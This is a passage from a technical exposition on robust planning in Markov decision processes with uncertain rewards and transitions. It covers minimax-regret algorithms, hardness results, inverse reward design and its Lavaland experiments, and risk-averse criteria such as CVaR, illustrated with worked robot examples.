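1. Solve the linear program for the reward functions on the list. This *master program* gives a policy f and a floor, since adding more reward functions can only raise the minimax regret.
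2. Find the reward function in R under which f has the largest regret. That regret is a ceiling, because f guarantees that its regret is never higher.
3. If the floor and the ceiling are equal, f is a minimax-regret policy. Otherwise, add the new reward function to the list and repeat.

For the robot at the dock, suppose the list starts with w = 3. The master program returns the policy of driving at once, with a floor of 0. The opponent then returns w = 0, under which driving at once has a regret of 1. With both values on the list, the master program returns the coin-tossing policy and a floor of 2/3. The opponent finds no regret above 2/3 for this policy, so the method stops.

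Regan and Boutilier write the hard part of step 2 as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its unknowns are the reward function, the value of each state under the rival policy, and a variable for each state-action pair that is 1 if the rival takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. When this variable is 1, the value of the state can be no higher than the value of taking that action. When it is 0, the program adds a constant large enough to make this limit irrelevant. The constant comes from solving two ordinary planning problems, one with every reward at its highest and one with every reward at its lowest.

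Regan and Boutilier tested the method on random MDPs with five actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and independent bounds on every reward. In 20 problems with ten states, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on minimax regret shrank quickly in the first rounds, so a planner can stop early and know how far the policy may be from the best. However, the time to find an exact solution grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and they judged the method feasible only for small MDPs. Solving the mixed-integer program took nearly all of that time. Computing maximin policies was much faster because each round needed only two linear programs.

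Their faster version lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the opponent's problem into a linear program. The state values in its solution may be wrong, because fractional switches loosen the constraints by part of the large constant. But the reward function it finds is still in R, so an ordinary planner can compute the true regret under it. Over 100 runs, the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10% and did not grow with the number of states. On a problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions, each calculation took less than three seconds.

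However, the relaxed method may miss the worst reward function, so it can underestimate a policy's maximum regret. Regan and Boutilier used it mainly to decide which questions to ask about the rewards, where missing the worst case does less harm than it would in a guarantee. The relaxed program's own optimum is a valid upper bound on that regret, but the large constants can make it very loose.

### Nondominated policies

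The opponent's search becomes easier with a list of the rival policies worth considering. A policy is *nondominated* if it is optimal under at least one reward function in R. The rival in the worst case is always nondominated, because under the worst reward function the opponent compares f with the best policy. Let Γ be a set of nondominated policies that includes an optimal one for every r in R. The largest regret of f is then the highest of the values

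maximize over r in R: r·(g − f),

one for each g in Γ. Each is a small linear program.

For the robot at the dock, Γ consists of waiting forever, which is best if w is below 1, and driving at once, which is best if w is above 1. For the robot at the patch, if R contains r1, r2 and all their mixtures, then staying, the detour and the shortcut are all nondominated.

Once Γ is known, duality can combine everything into one linear program, as it did for maximin over a polytope Cr ≤ d:

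minimize δ over f, δ and the yᵢ, subject to

d·yᵢ ≤ δ, Cᵀyᵢ = gᵢ − f and yᵢ ≥ 0 for every gᵢ in Γ,

f in F.

Xu and Mannor proposed a version that describes f as a random mixture of the policies in Γ. Regan and Boutilier found that this version took more than 100 seconds when Γ had over 1,000 members, and that the program above was only slightly faster. The best-performing approach kept constraint generation and used Γ only for the opponent's step. In random problems with three to seven states, it took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer method.

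#### Finding the set

That comparison takes Γ as given, and Γ itself can be very large. With |S| states and |A| actions there may be as many as |A| to the power |S| nondominated policies. Regan and Boutilier's *πWitness* algorithm finds them by testing small changes to the policies it already has:

1. Start with a policy that is optimal for any reward function in R.
2. For each policy found so far, and each state and action, consider taking that action once when starting in that state and then following the policy as before.
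3. Use a linear program to look for a reward function in R under which this changed policy beats every policy on the list. Such a reward function is a "witness" that something is missing.
4. Plan for the witness with an ordinary solver and add the resulting policy to the list. Stop when no change to any listed policy has a witness.

The algorithm cannot stop before the list contains an optimal policy for every r. Suppose no listed policy is optimal for some r, and take the listed policy with the highest value under r. By a standard result on MDPs, some one-time change of action improves any policy that is not optimal. The improved policy has a higher value under r than every listed policy, so step 3 would have found a witness.

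The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, the number of constraints on R and the number of policies in Γ. Minimax regret is therefore tractable for any class of problems in which Γ stays small. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the size of Γ depended far more on the number of independent quantities in the reward function than on the number of states. With two such quantities, increasing the states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from 3.5 to 11.3 and the running time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds. With 64 states and more quantities, the numbers rose steeply:

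| Independent reward quantities | Average size of Γ | Average πWitness time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A designer can use these methods on a fairly large MDP if the reward is built from a few features, but not on even a modest one if every state-action pair's reward is left unspecified.

A planner can also compute only part of Γ. This gives the opponent fewer rival policies to choose from, so the calculated regret may again be too low, but Regan and Boutilier found that small subsets gave very close approximations. Their 2011 follow-up, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, adjusts the subset while a user answers questions. Each answer removes part of R, and the planner can then drop policies that are not optimal for any of the remaining reward functions.

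#### Moving from region to region

πWitness slows down as its list grows, because the linear program in step 3 has a constraint for every policy found so far. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, avoid this by using the shape of the reward set. A given policy is optimal when no action in any state has a higher value than the policy's own action. With known transitions these conditions are linear inequalities in r, so each nondominated policy is optimal in one flat-sided region of R, and together the regions cover R.

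The algorithm starts at any reward function, plans for it and computes the boundaries of its region. For each boundary, it solves a linear program to look for a reward function just on the other side. It plans for that reward function, adds the policy if it is new, and continues until it has crossed every boundary. For the mixtures of r1 and r2 at the patch, the regions lie in a row, with boundaries where r1 has probability 1/9 and 9/11. Starting from r2, the algorithm crosses both boundaries and finds all three policies.

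None of these linear programs gets larger as the list grows, so the total time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies. In Oh and Kim's tests, the exact algorithm was typically orders of magnitude faster than πWitness. With either method, finding Γ took most of the time needed to compute a minimax-regret policy.

A quicker version follows random straight lines through R and collects the policies whose regions they cross. Oh and Kim tested it on problems with 64 states, five actions, four reward quantities and an average of about 10,700 nondominated policies. It brought the error in minimax regret below 10% in 19 seconds and below 1% in 33 seconds. πWitness, stopped early, took 147 seconds to get below 10% and did not reach 1% within the 20-minute limit. However, it needed only 56 policies to get below 10%, compared with 575 for the random-line method.

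### When the transitions are uncertain too

All the methods so far assume that the transitions are known, so that each policy has a single occupancy measure. If the candidates are whole MDPs with different transition probabilities, the same policy has a different occupancy measure fᵢ in each of them. A planner that can't tell which MDP it is in needs

fᵢ(s, a) / Σ fᵢ(s, ·)

to be the same for every i, because this ratio is the probability of choosing a in s. These conditions multiply unknowns together, so the problem is no longer a linear program even for a short list.

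*Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) deals with uncertainty in both rewards and transitions. It gives a mixed-integer program for the best deterministic policy on a list of sampled MDPs. For larger problems it uses a simpler quantity, cumulative expected myopic regret, which compares the immediate reward of each chosen action with the best immediate reward available in the same state and adds up the differences. Minimizing this quantity can produce a poor policy, as in the example of the robot at the dock. Driving has a reward of −1 and waiting has a reward of 0, so the robot stays at the dock, with a true regret of 2, even if its designers are certain that working in the field is worth 3.

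Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, compare each action with optimal behaviour over the whole future. In terms of discounted rewards, let

gap(s, a) = V\*(s) − [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)],

where V\*(s) is the best return from state s onward and the sum runs over the next states s′. The gap is the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a policy from s is then its expected gap in s plus the discounted regret from the next state. Added up over the whole run, this gives

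regret = Σ f(s, a) · gap(s, a).

If w = 3, waiting at the dock has a gap of 2 − 1 = 1 and driving has a gap of 0. If w = 0, the two gaps are swapped. The expected discounted number of times the coin-tossing robot takes each action is 2/3, so its regret is 2/3 in both cases, as before.

This recursion makes dynamic programming possible, provided the opponent may choose a new candidate after every action. Rigter and colleagues originally claimed that the result is exact when the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the others. In 2023 they attached a corrigendum describing an error in the paper.

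The robot at the dock is a counterexample to the claim of exactness. Only w is uncertain, so independence holds trivially. But the step-by-step opponent can set w to 3 whenever the robot waits and to 0 whenever it drives, which gives every action at the dock a gap of 1. The step-by-step calculation therefore gives the coin-tossing policy a regret of 4/3, twice the true figure, and ranks it below driving at once, whose largest regret is 1. The gap at the dock depends on the reward in the field, so the gaps can be dependent even when the rewards are independent.

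When the uncertainties are linked, Rigter and colleagues approximate the regret by making the opponent keep one candidate for n steps at a time. The calculated regret is always an upper bound on the true regret, and multiplying n by a whole number never raises the lowest achievable bound. In the example with the red and blue buttons, blocks of two steps already give the correct regret of 1 for pressing different buttons. However, the program for each block can grow exponentially with n.

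They tested the method on random treatment problems, a rescue task with unknown swamps and obstacles, and an underwater glider crossing part of the Norwegian Sea in uncertain currents. In 250 treatment problems, they divided each method's largest regret by that of the worst method. This ratio averaged 0.60 with one-step blocks and 0.50 with three-step blocks, but computing time rose from 5 to 78 seconds. The ratio for myopic regret was about 0.9, even with the same blocks. In the other two tasks, longer blocks also outperformed the exact mixed-integer program of Ahmed and colleagues. That program finds the best deterministic policy that depends only on the state, whereas a policy within a block can also depend on the time step.

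### What makes the problem hard, and what a second policy adds

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding one deterministic, memoryless policy for a list of MDPs is NP-hard. They do this by translating 3-SAT into a planning problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₅ is true", can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

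In the planning problem, each variable has a state where the agent chooses true or false, and each clause has its own MDP. If a choice satisfies the clause, the agent moves to an exit and receives a reward with a value of 1, regardless of when it arrives. Otherwise the agent moves to the next variable. If no choice satisfies the clause, it receives nothing. A policy is therefore an assignment of truth values, and it has zero regret in every MDP exactly when it satisfies every clause.

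The MDPs in this proof have the same rewards and differ only in their transitions. Lutz and colleagues state the result for deterministic policies, but allowing randomization would not make the problem they construct easier. A randomized policy with zero regret must satisfy every clause however its random choices turn out, so any assignment it might produce solves the puzzle. Memory does not help either, because the agent sees the same states in the same order in every MDP until it reaches the exit.

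Requiring a deterministic policy can also be enough to make the problem hard, even with known transitions and only two reward functions. Suppose the robot with the red and blue buttons passes through many rooms, and pressing the correct button in room s is worth aₛ. The best deterministic plan makes the total value of the rooms where it presses red as close as possible to the total where it presses blue, which is the number-splitting problem again. A robot that may randomize can avoid this problem by tossing a coin in each room.

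| Candidates | Policies allowed | Computing minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| A list of reward functions, known transitions | Randomized | One linear program |
| A list of reward functions, known transitions | Deterministic only | NP-hard, even for two reward functions |
| A polytope of reward functions, known transitions | Randomized | NP-hard |
| A list of MDPs with different transitions | Deterministic or randomized | NP-hard |

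Maximin over a polytope of reward functions is easier, since it needs only one linear program. According to *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu showed how to compute the best randomized maximin policies efficiently when only the rewards are uncertain and an opponent can change them in a limited number of states.

Lutz and colleagues also consider an agent that learns which MDP it is in just before it starts, but can choose only among k policies prepared in advance. A rescue team, for example, can train for only a few plans before it sees which roads are blocked. Their algorithm, KAPS, divides the MDPs into k groups and finds the best deterministic policy for each group. It searches over both groupings and policies by branch and bound, discarding any branch that provably cannot improve on the best solution so far.

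With k = 1, the problem is ordinary minimax regret for deterministic policies. Given five minutes for each of 13 test problems, KAPS proved its answer optimal in nine, and the mixed-integer program of Ahmed and colleagues did so in three. The method of Rigter and colleagues with three-step blocks often matched the best regret found but sometimes did much worse. In a taxi problem with 501 states, its regret was 38.9, while KAPS achieved 12.5. It is worth first trying a simple method that computes the optimal policy for each candidate and keeps the policy with the smallest maximum regret. This method matched KAPS in five of the 13 problems and took about a second or less in each.

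In all six types of problem that Lutz and colleagues tested, adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition. In a power-management problem and a frozen-lake crossing problem, two policies eliminated regret. The same can happen with the robot at the patch of ground. Its best single deterministic policy, the detour, has a largest regret of 2. If the robot can identify the ground before setting off, it can choose between staying and taking the shortcut, which reduces the regret to zero and makes the detour unnecessary.

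## Planning cautiously with inverse reward design

The methods so far start from a given set of reward functions, but a designer may have only a proxy reward and no list of alternatives. *Inverse reward design* uses the proxy to infer a posterior over the intended reward function. A planner can then sample reward functions from this posterior and look for a policy that performs well even under the worst of them.

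*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces the method with a robot that has to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. Its designer writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot is then used in a place with lava, which the designer never considered. The reward function therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximizes this function may drive into it.

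### The proxy as evidence

The central assumption is that designers tend to write proxy rewards that produce good behaviour, as judged by the intended reward, in the *training environment*. This environment can be a real test site or just the situations the designer imagined. Because the assumption covers only that environment, the proxy is strong evidence about the intended reward for grass but no evidence about the reward for lava.

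Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, a designer who wanted the robot to cut across the lawn would have written a different reward function, so the inference depends on which other reward functions the designer could have written.

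### From a proxy to a posterior

Let φ(ξ) be the feature totals of a trajectory ξ, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. The reward for the trajectory is w·φ(ξ), where w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The designer has written proxy weights w̃, and the aim is to infer the intended weights. There are three steps:

1. Plan with the proxy in the training environment and record the average feature totals φ̃ of the resulting trajectories.
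2. Suppose the intended weights are w. The recorded behaviour is then worth w·φ̃, and the model gives the designer a probability of exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w) of writing this proxy. The normalizer Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃′) over all the proxies the designer could have written, where φ̃′ are the feature totals that each would produce.
3. Apply Bayes' rule with a prior P(w):

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

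The parameter β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, so the proxy carries no information and the posterior equals the prior. A designer with a very large β almost always picks the best proxy available. (In step 1, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a planner that is only approximately optimal and chooses each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy reward.)

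Suppose the robot can reach the target in the training environment either by a dirt road, at a cost of 4, or by crossing two cells of grass. Each grass cell costs either 1 or 3, and the two are equally likely beforehand. The designer can write a proxy that sends the robot along the road or one that sends it over the grass, and writes the first. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is

e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.88 if grass costs 3,

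e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.12 if grass costs 1.

The posterior probability that grass costs 3 is therefore 0.88. With β = 2 it is 0.98.

The numerators are the same because the road contains no grass and has a reward of −4 either way. All the evidence therefore comes from the normalizer, which reflects the alternative the designer did not choose.

### Approximating the normalizer

The normalizer here depends on w, so it can't be ignored as it can in the many Bayesian calculations where it is the same for every candidate. It is also very slow to compute, because it sums a term for every possible proxy, and each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations.

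The first replaces the full collection of proxies with a random sample. One plans for each sampled proxy, records the feature totals φ₁, …, φ_N, and uses

exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ),

where φ_w are the feature totals of the behaviour that is best under w itself. They found that this extra term helped. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this is because a sum of exponentials is close to its largest term, and no behaviour scores higher under w than φ_w. Without the extra term, a candidate under which all the sampled behaviours happened to be poor would have a tiny normalizer and so would look far too likely. The price is one more planning problem for every candidate w.

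The second approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

With this normalizer, the posterior matches that of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method of inferring rewards from demonstrations, given β demonstrations with average feature totals φ̃. In effect, the robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training and treats that behavior as β expert demonstrations. In the grass example, this gives the same posterior as the exact formula.

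### What the training environment leaves open

We now add a weight for lava. No trajectory in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava total is zero in φ̃ and in every term of the normalizer. The lava weight is always multiplied by zero, so the probability of the proxy is the same whether lava is worth −100, 0 or 100. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. Likewise, the proxy for the robot at the strange patch of ground was written for places without such ground, so it cannot change the probabilities of r1 and r2.

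The value the designer wrote for lava doesn't matter either. If the designer deliberately wrote −100 but only considered environments without lava, the robot is just as uncertain about lava as if the designer had forgotten it. The remedy is to add lava to the training environment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell advised doing this for any part of the deployment environment that training doesn't represent well.

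A feature can also be present in training without providing any information about its weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same amounts to the feature totals of every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged, because this scales the numerator and the normalizer by the same factor. A gate that every route passes through exactly once is therefore as uninformative as lava that no route crosses. If two sensors always agree in training, behaviour there depends only on the sum of their weights, so the proxy provides no information about how to divide that sum between them.

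### Planning for the worst sampled reward

Maximizing expected return under the posterior would waste most of this work, since it is the same as planning with the mean reward function. If the prior over lava's reward weight is symmetric around zero, the mean weight is zero, and the robot crosses lava as readily as neutral ground. Hadfield-Menell conceded on AXRP that this can be reasonable because, as far as the robot can tell, the unknown terrain might be a magic carpet that carries it to the target.

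The argument for caution there is that the model leaves out catastrophes and dead ends, which are real possibilities. One could write them into the prior instead. A 1% chance that lava is worth −1,000 lowers its mean weight by 10, which may be enough to keep the robot away. But Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out that extreme positive and negative values would cancel out, so the prior would need to be lopsided, and somebody would have to decide by how much. Risk-averse planning avoids having to specify this.

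The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* samples weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and plans for the worst of them in one of two ways. The *trajectory-wide* method takes the minimum once for the whole trajectory:

maximize over ξ: the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ).

The *step-by-step* method takes a separate minimum in each state sₜ along the way:

maximize over ξ: Σₜ (the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(sₜ)).

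The trajectory-wide method is maximin over a list of reward functions, so the linear program for such lists solves it if the robot may randomize. The step-by-step method assumes the stronger opponent, who can pick a new reward function at every step. It is easier to compute because, as with independent bounds, one can give each state its lowest sampled reward and then use an ordinary planner.

The two methods can disagree even with two samples and two kinds of terrain:

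| | Terrain A | Terrain B | Crossing both | Safe path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | −3 | +1 | −2 | −4 |
| Second sample | +1 | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| Trajectory-wide minimum | | | −2 | −4 |
| Step-by-step minimum | −3 | −3 | −6 | −4 |

The trajectory-wide method crosses both terrains, while the step-by-step method takes the safe path. If these two samples are the only possibilities, the safe path is a mistake, because it is worse by 2 under both. The step-by-step method guards against a third possibility, in which A and B are both worth −3.

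With a real posterior, this third possibility may be quite likely but missing from the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two methods before their main experiment and found the step-by-step method substantially more robust. No other planning choice they varied made as much difference. They suggest the step-by-step method is more robust because it can take the worst case for each type of terrain from a different sample, while the trajectory-wide method needs one sample that has the worst case for every type at once.

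The difference can be large. Suppose there are five unfamiliar types of terrain, each independently harmful with probability 1/2, and the planner draws ten samples. The chance that at least one sample makes all five harmful is 27%, while the chance that each type is harmful in at least one sample is 99.5%. The step-by-step method therefore compensates for having few samples. With many more samples, this benefit would shrink, and mistakes like the one in the table would matter more.

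The number of samples also affects how cautious the robot is. Hadfield-Menell notes that the minimum over a sample lies near a low percentile of the distribution of returns. For a single plan, the chance that a new draw from the posterior would be worse than all N samples is 1/(N + 1), or about 9% for ten samples and 1% for a hundred. If the prior has no lower limit, as with a normal distribution, the minimum keeps falling as the sample grows. Drawing more samples to make the calculation more accurate therefore makes the robot more cautious. With conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over a chosen worst fraction of the posterior, the designer chooses the degree of caution explicitly.

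### Choosing a reference point

Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that finding out why took a long time. The cause was arbitrary constants in the sampled reward functions.

Suppose all trajectories have the same number of steps and the features record only the type of terrain at each step. Adding a constant to the weight of every terrain type then raises the reward of every trajectory by the same amount. The differences in reward between trajectories stay the same, so the proxy gives no evidence about the constant, and the constant can drift during sampling. This drift doesn't affect the choice of plan when the planner averages over samples, because each constant adds the same amount to every plan, but it can change the choice when the planner takes a minimum over samples.

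For example, subtracting 100 from every return under r1 for the robot at the strange patch gives −100 for staying, −92 for the detour and −90 for the shortcut, all far below the returns under r2. The worst case is now always r1, where the ground is harmless, so the maximin choice switches from staying to taking the shortcut, although neither the evidence nor anyone's preferences have changed.

To compare the samples fairly, the planner needs a reference point, an outcome that counts as zero under every sampled reward function. It subtracts an offset cᵢ from each sampled reward and solves

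maximize over ξ: the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** The features of the starting state count as zero, so the robot tries to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The training feature counts.** The offset is wᵢ·φ̃, the value of what the proxy would have made the robot do in training. When uncertain, the robot tries to reproduce the feature totals it would have had there. This is Syed and Schapire's rule with the proxy's behaviour in place of the expert's.
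- **The log normalizer.** The offset is log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ, which measures roughly how much reward is available under wᵢ.

For the robot at the patch, the choice of reference point settles the outcome. The table gives the lowest score of each policy across r1 and r2 after subtracting the offset:

| What counts as zero | Stay | Detour | Shortcut | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0 | −1 | −10 | Stay |
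| Taking the detour | −8 | 0 | −9 | Detour |
| Taking the shortcut | −10 | −2 | 0 | Shortcut |
| The log normalizer | −10.1 | −2.1 | −10.3 | Detour |
| The best policy (regret) | −10 | −2 | −10 | Detour |

In the first three rows, the rule picks the reference policy. That policy scores zero under every reward function, so another policy can replace it only by scoring higher under all of them, and no policy here scores higher than another under both r1 and r2. Measuring from the initial state therefore strongly favours doing nothing.

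The log normalizer does not favour a particular policy in this way. It is at least as high as the best achievable reward and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of trajectories. If each of the robot's three options is a single trajectory, the best return under r1 is 10 and the offset is log(e⁰ + e⁸ + e¹⁰) ≈ 10.1, while under r2 the best return is 0 and the offset is log(e⁰ + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.3. The resulting rule is a soft version of minimax regret and chooses the same option here.

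In the preliminary comparison, the training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route around the new terrain. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said the designer uses the reference point to specify what the robot should do when it doesn't know what to do. The posterior cannot supply this because the question only arises where there is no more evidence to inform it.

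### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, target and lava cells on which a robot can move in four directions. The intended reward favours reaching a target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The maps are random, but neighbouring cells tend to match.

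In each test, one robot maximized the proxy reward literally, and two others planned for the worst case over posterior samples, each using a different approximation of the normalizer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recorded the fraction of runs in which each robot entered lava.

#### Side effects and reward hacking

In the first two tests, the robot observes the terrain type through simple indicators, and the proxy weights are random. In the side-effect test, the indicator for lava is always zero in training. The literal robot uses the random weight the proxy gives this indicator. For the cautious robots, the weight stays as uncertain as it was under the prior, so lava has a low reward in the worst case over the samples.

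The second test models *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer did not intend. The robot has two sensors, each with its own indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agree in training, but in the test maps the first sensor registers lava as a target and the second registers it as grass. A literal robot whose proxy relies on the first sensor heads for the lava if the lava is closer than a real target.

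Suppose that behaviour in training fixes the combined weight of the two target indicators at 10 and the combined weight of the two grass indicators at −2. A real target is then worth 10 no matter how the weight is divided between the sensors. A lava cell is worth 10 if all the weight is on the first sensor, but −2 if all of it is on the second. The cautious robot therefore prefers a cell that both sensors identify as a target.

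Inverse reward design reduced lava entries in both tests, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as reliable in simple problems of this kind. They give the entry rates only in a bar chart, without exact figures. The scale runs to 0.4 for these two tests and to 0.8 for the two harder ones below.

The result of the side-effect test follows almost directly from the set-up, as in Huang and colleagues' test with a fifth terrain. The reward-hacking test is more informative because each indicator does appear in training, and the robot has to infer that, since the indicators agreed there, training did not show which of them matters.

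#### Hidden terrain

Real environments rarely include an indicator for what the designer forgot. In the two harder tests, the robot therefore observes only 50 numerical features in each cell. Each type of terrain has its own normal distribution over these features, and neither the robot nor the designer has an indicator for lava. The designer wants to assign rewards of 1 to targets, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass.

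In one version, the designer collects 1,000 examples of the three familiar types and fits a linear function from the 50 features to these values. The fitted function gives lava an arbitrary value. With 50 weights, many other functions would have led to similar behaviour in training while giving lava a low value. The posterior assigns these functions about equal probability, so planning for the worst case keeps the robot away from lava. The results were close to those of the simple tests, which is the paper's best evidence that the method can detect an unfamiliar terrain without advance information about what to look for.

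In the other version, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attaches the rewards to the labels. All the robots did much worse. The classifier has to give every lava cell one of these three labels, so on a map with several lava cells there is a good chance it labels at least one as a target. The literal robot may then drive to that cell. Inverse reward design also has trouble, because its posterior is over linear functions of the raw features, while the behaviour it has to explain depends on the labels, which are not linear in those features.

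The experiments measure only whether the robot entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly, although the cautious robots in the paper's illustrations do reach the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose the step-by-step minimum and the reference point by comparing the options on the side-effect and reward-hacking tasks, so the results for those two tasks may be somewhat inflated.

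### Limits and later work

The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if gold had not appeared in training, the robot would avoid a giant pot of it just as it avoids lava. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses the same model of the designer to choose the questions.

A second limit is that the prior must contain a reward function close to the intended one. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would value the terrains correctly. The posterior would then be spread over wrong reward functions, and planning for the worst of them would offer little protection. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) addresses the earlier stage of choosing features. Its procedure breaks a task down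 into basic objectives and measurable outcomes, selects the terms of a linear reward function, and then fits the weights by asking for preferences. It keeps track of all the weights that agree with the answers so far, which form a reward set of the kind used for maximin and minimax regret. *RDA* (2026) also addresses the forward problem of reward design, by searching for a reward function whose learned policy satisfies a given instruction. Inverse reward design could use the resulting reward function as its proxy.

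The model of the designer is also simple, because it assumes that errors are random, whereas a person may overlook the same kind of thing every time. This matters more when there are several proxies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combines them by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the proxies are independent given the intended reward. In the grass example, a second proxy like the first raises the probability that grass costs 3 from 0.88 to 0.98. If both proxies come from the same misconception, the second adds no evidence, but the robot still becomes more certain. The method then plans with the mean reward function, so the planning step does not offset this overconfidence.

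The model also ignores how designers choose training environments. As Hadfield-Menell observed on AXRP, designers tend to pick environments that bring out what they think is important, so the choice is evidence about the intended reward.

The method solves planning problems during inference, which restricts it to small environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test it with human designers.

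Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tested cautious planning on 12 × 12 grids. As the robot encountered new environments, simulated answers from a designer narrowed the posterior. Two planners used the lowest reward in each state over 10 or 100 samples. The other two used the mean reward in each state minus the variance multiplied by 1 or 100. A multiplier of 1 gave the best combination of low regret and low variance. When each batch of environments introduced new features and the robot was still very uncertain, caution nearly halved the variance of its return.

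However, the cautious planner took very safe routes that earned much less reward until the answers had nearly settled the reward function. In one environment that Liampas illustrates, the planner with 100 samples and the one with the heavy variance penalty both stayed close to the start. Liampas calls this "blindness to success".

A variance penalty can also fail because it counts unexpectedly good outcomes against a plan. Suppose one action is certain to give −5 and another gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so with a coefficient of 1 its score is −20, and the planner chooses the certain loss over an action that cannot lose anything. Liampas notes the same danger for large coefficients, where a robot might do something harmful because it is certain of the result. The worst-case rule chooses the second action, since its lowest value is 0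 rather than −5.

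## Balancing average return against the worst part of a posterior

A planner can use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) instead of the minimum return over posterior samples. A policy's CVaR is its average return over the fraction q of the posterior where its return is lowest. With a *tail fraction* of q = 0.05, the average covers the worst 5%.

### Between the average and the worst case

Take the robot at the strange patch of ground, with probability 0.9 on r1, under which the ground is harmless. The shortcut has a return of 10 under r1 and −10 under r2. If q is at most 0.1, the tail contains only r2 and the CVaR is −10. If q is larger, r2 takes up 0.1 of the tail and r1 the other q − 0.1, so the CVaR is

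[0.1·(−10) + (q − 0.1)·10] / q = 10 − 2/q.

The same calculation gives 8 − 0.9/q for the detour and 0 for staying. The shortcut is therefore better than the detour if q is above 0.55, and the detour is better than staying if q is above 0.9/8 = 0.1125.

| Tail fraction q | Stay | Detour | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.1 | 8 | Shortcut |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6.2 | 6 | Detour |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | Detour |
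| 0.1 or less | 0 | −1 | −10 | Stay |

At q = 1, the tail is the whole posterior, so CVaR is the expected return. At q = 0.1 or less, CVaR is the lowest return, so the robot makes the maximin choice.

Shrinking the tail has the same effect as raising the probability of r2 from 0.1 to 0.1/q, capped at 1. In general, CVaR is the lowest expected return an opponent can cause by changing the posterior probabilities without multiplying any of them by more than 1/q. Maximizing CVaR is therefore a maximin problem over a set of mean reward functions, and q determines the size of that set.

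Another way to move between the mean and the worst case is to replace an uncertain reward r with −β log E[exp(−r/β)], as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) does for language models trained on human preferences. This approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case as β shrinks. Applied to the returns of the robot at the patch, it selects the shortcut for β above about 21 and staying for β below about 0.43. But β is in units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies these thresholds by ten, while the thresholds for q stay the same. The paper suggests CVaR for posteriors with heavy tails, where the mean of the exponential is hard to estimate.

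### Uncertain rewards and bad luck

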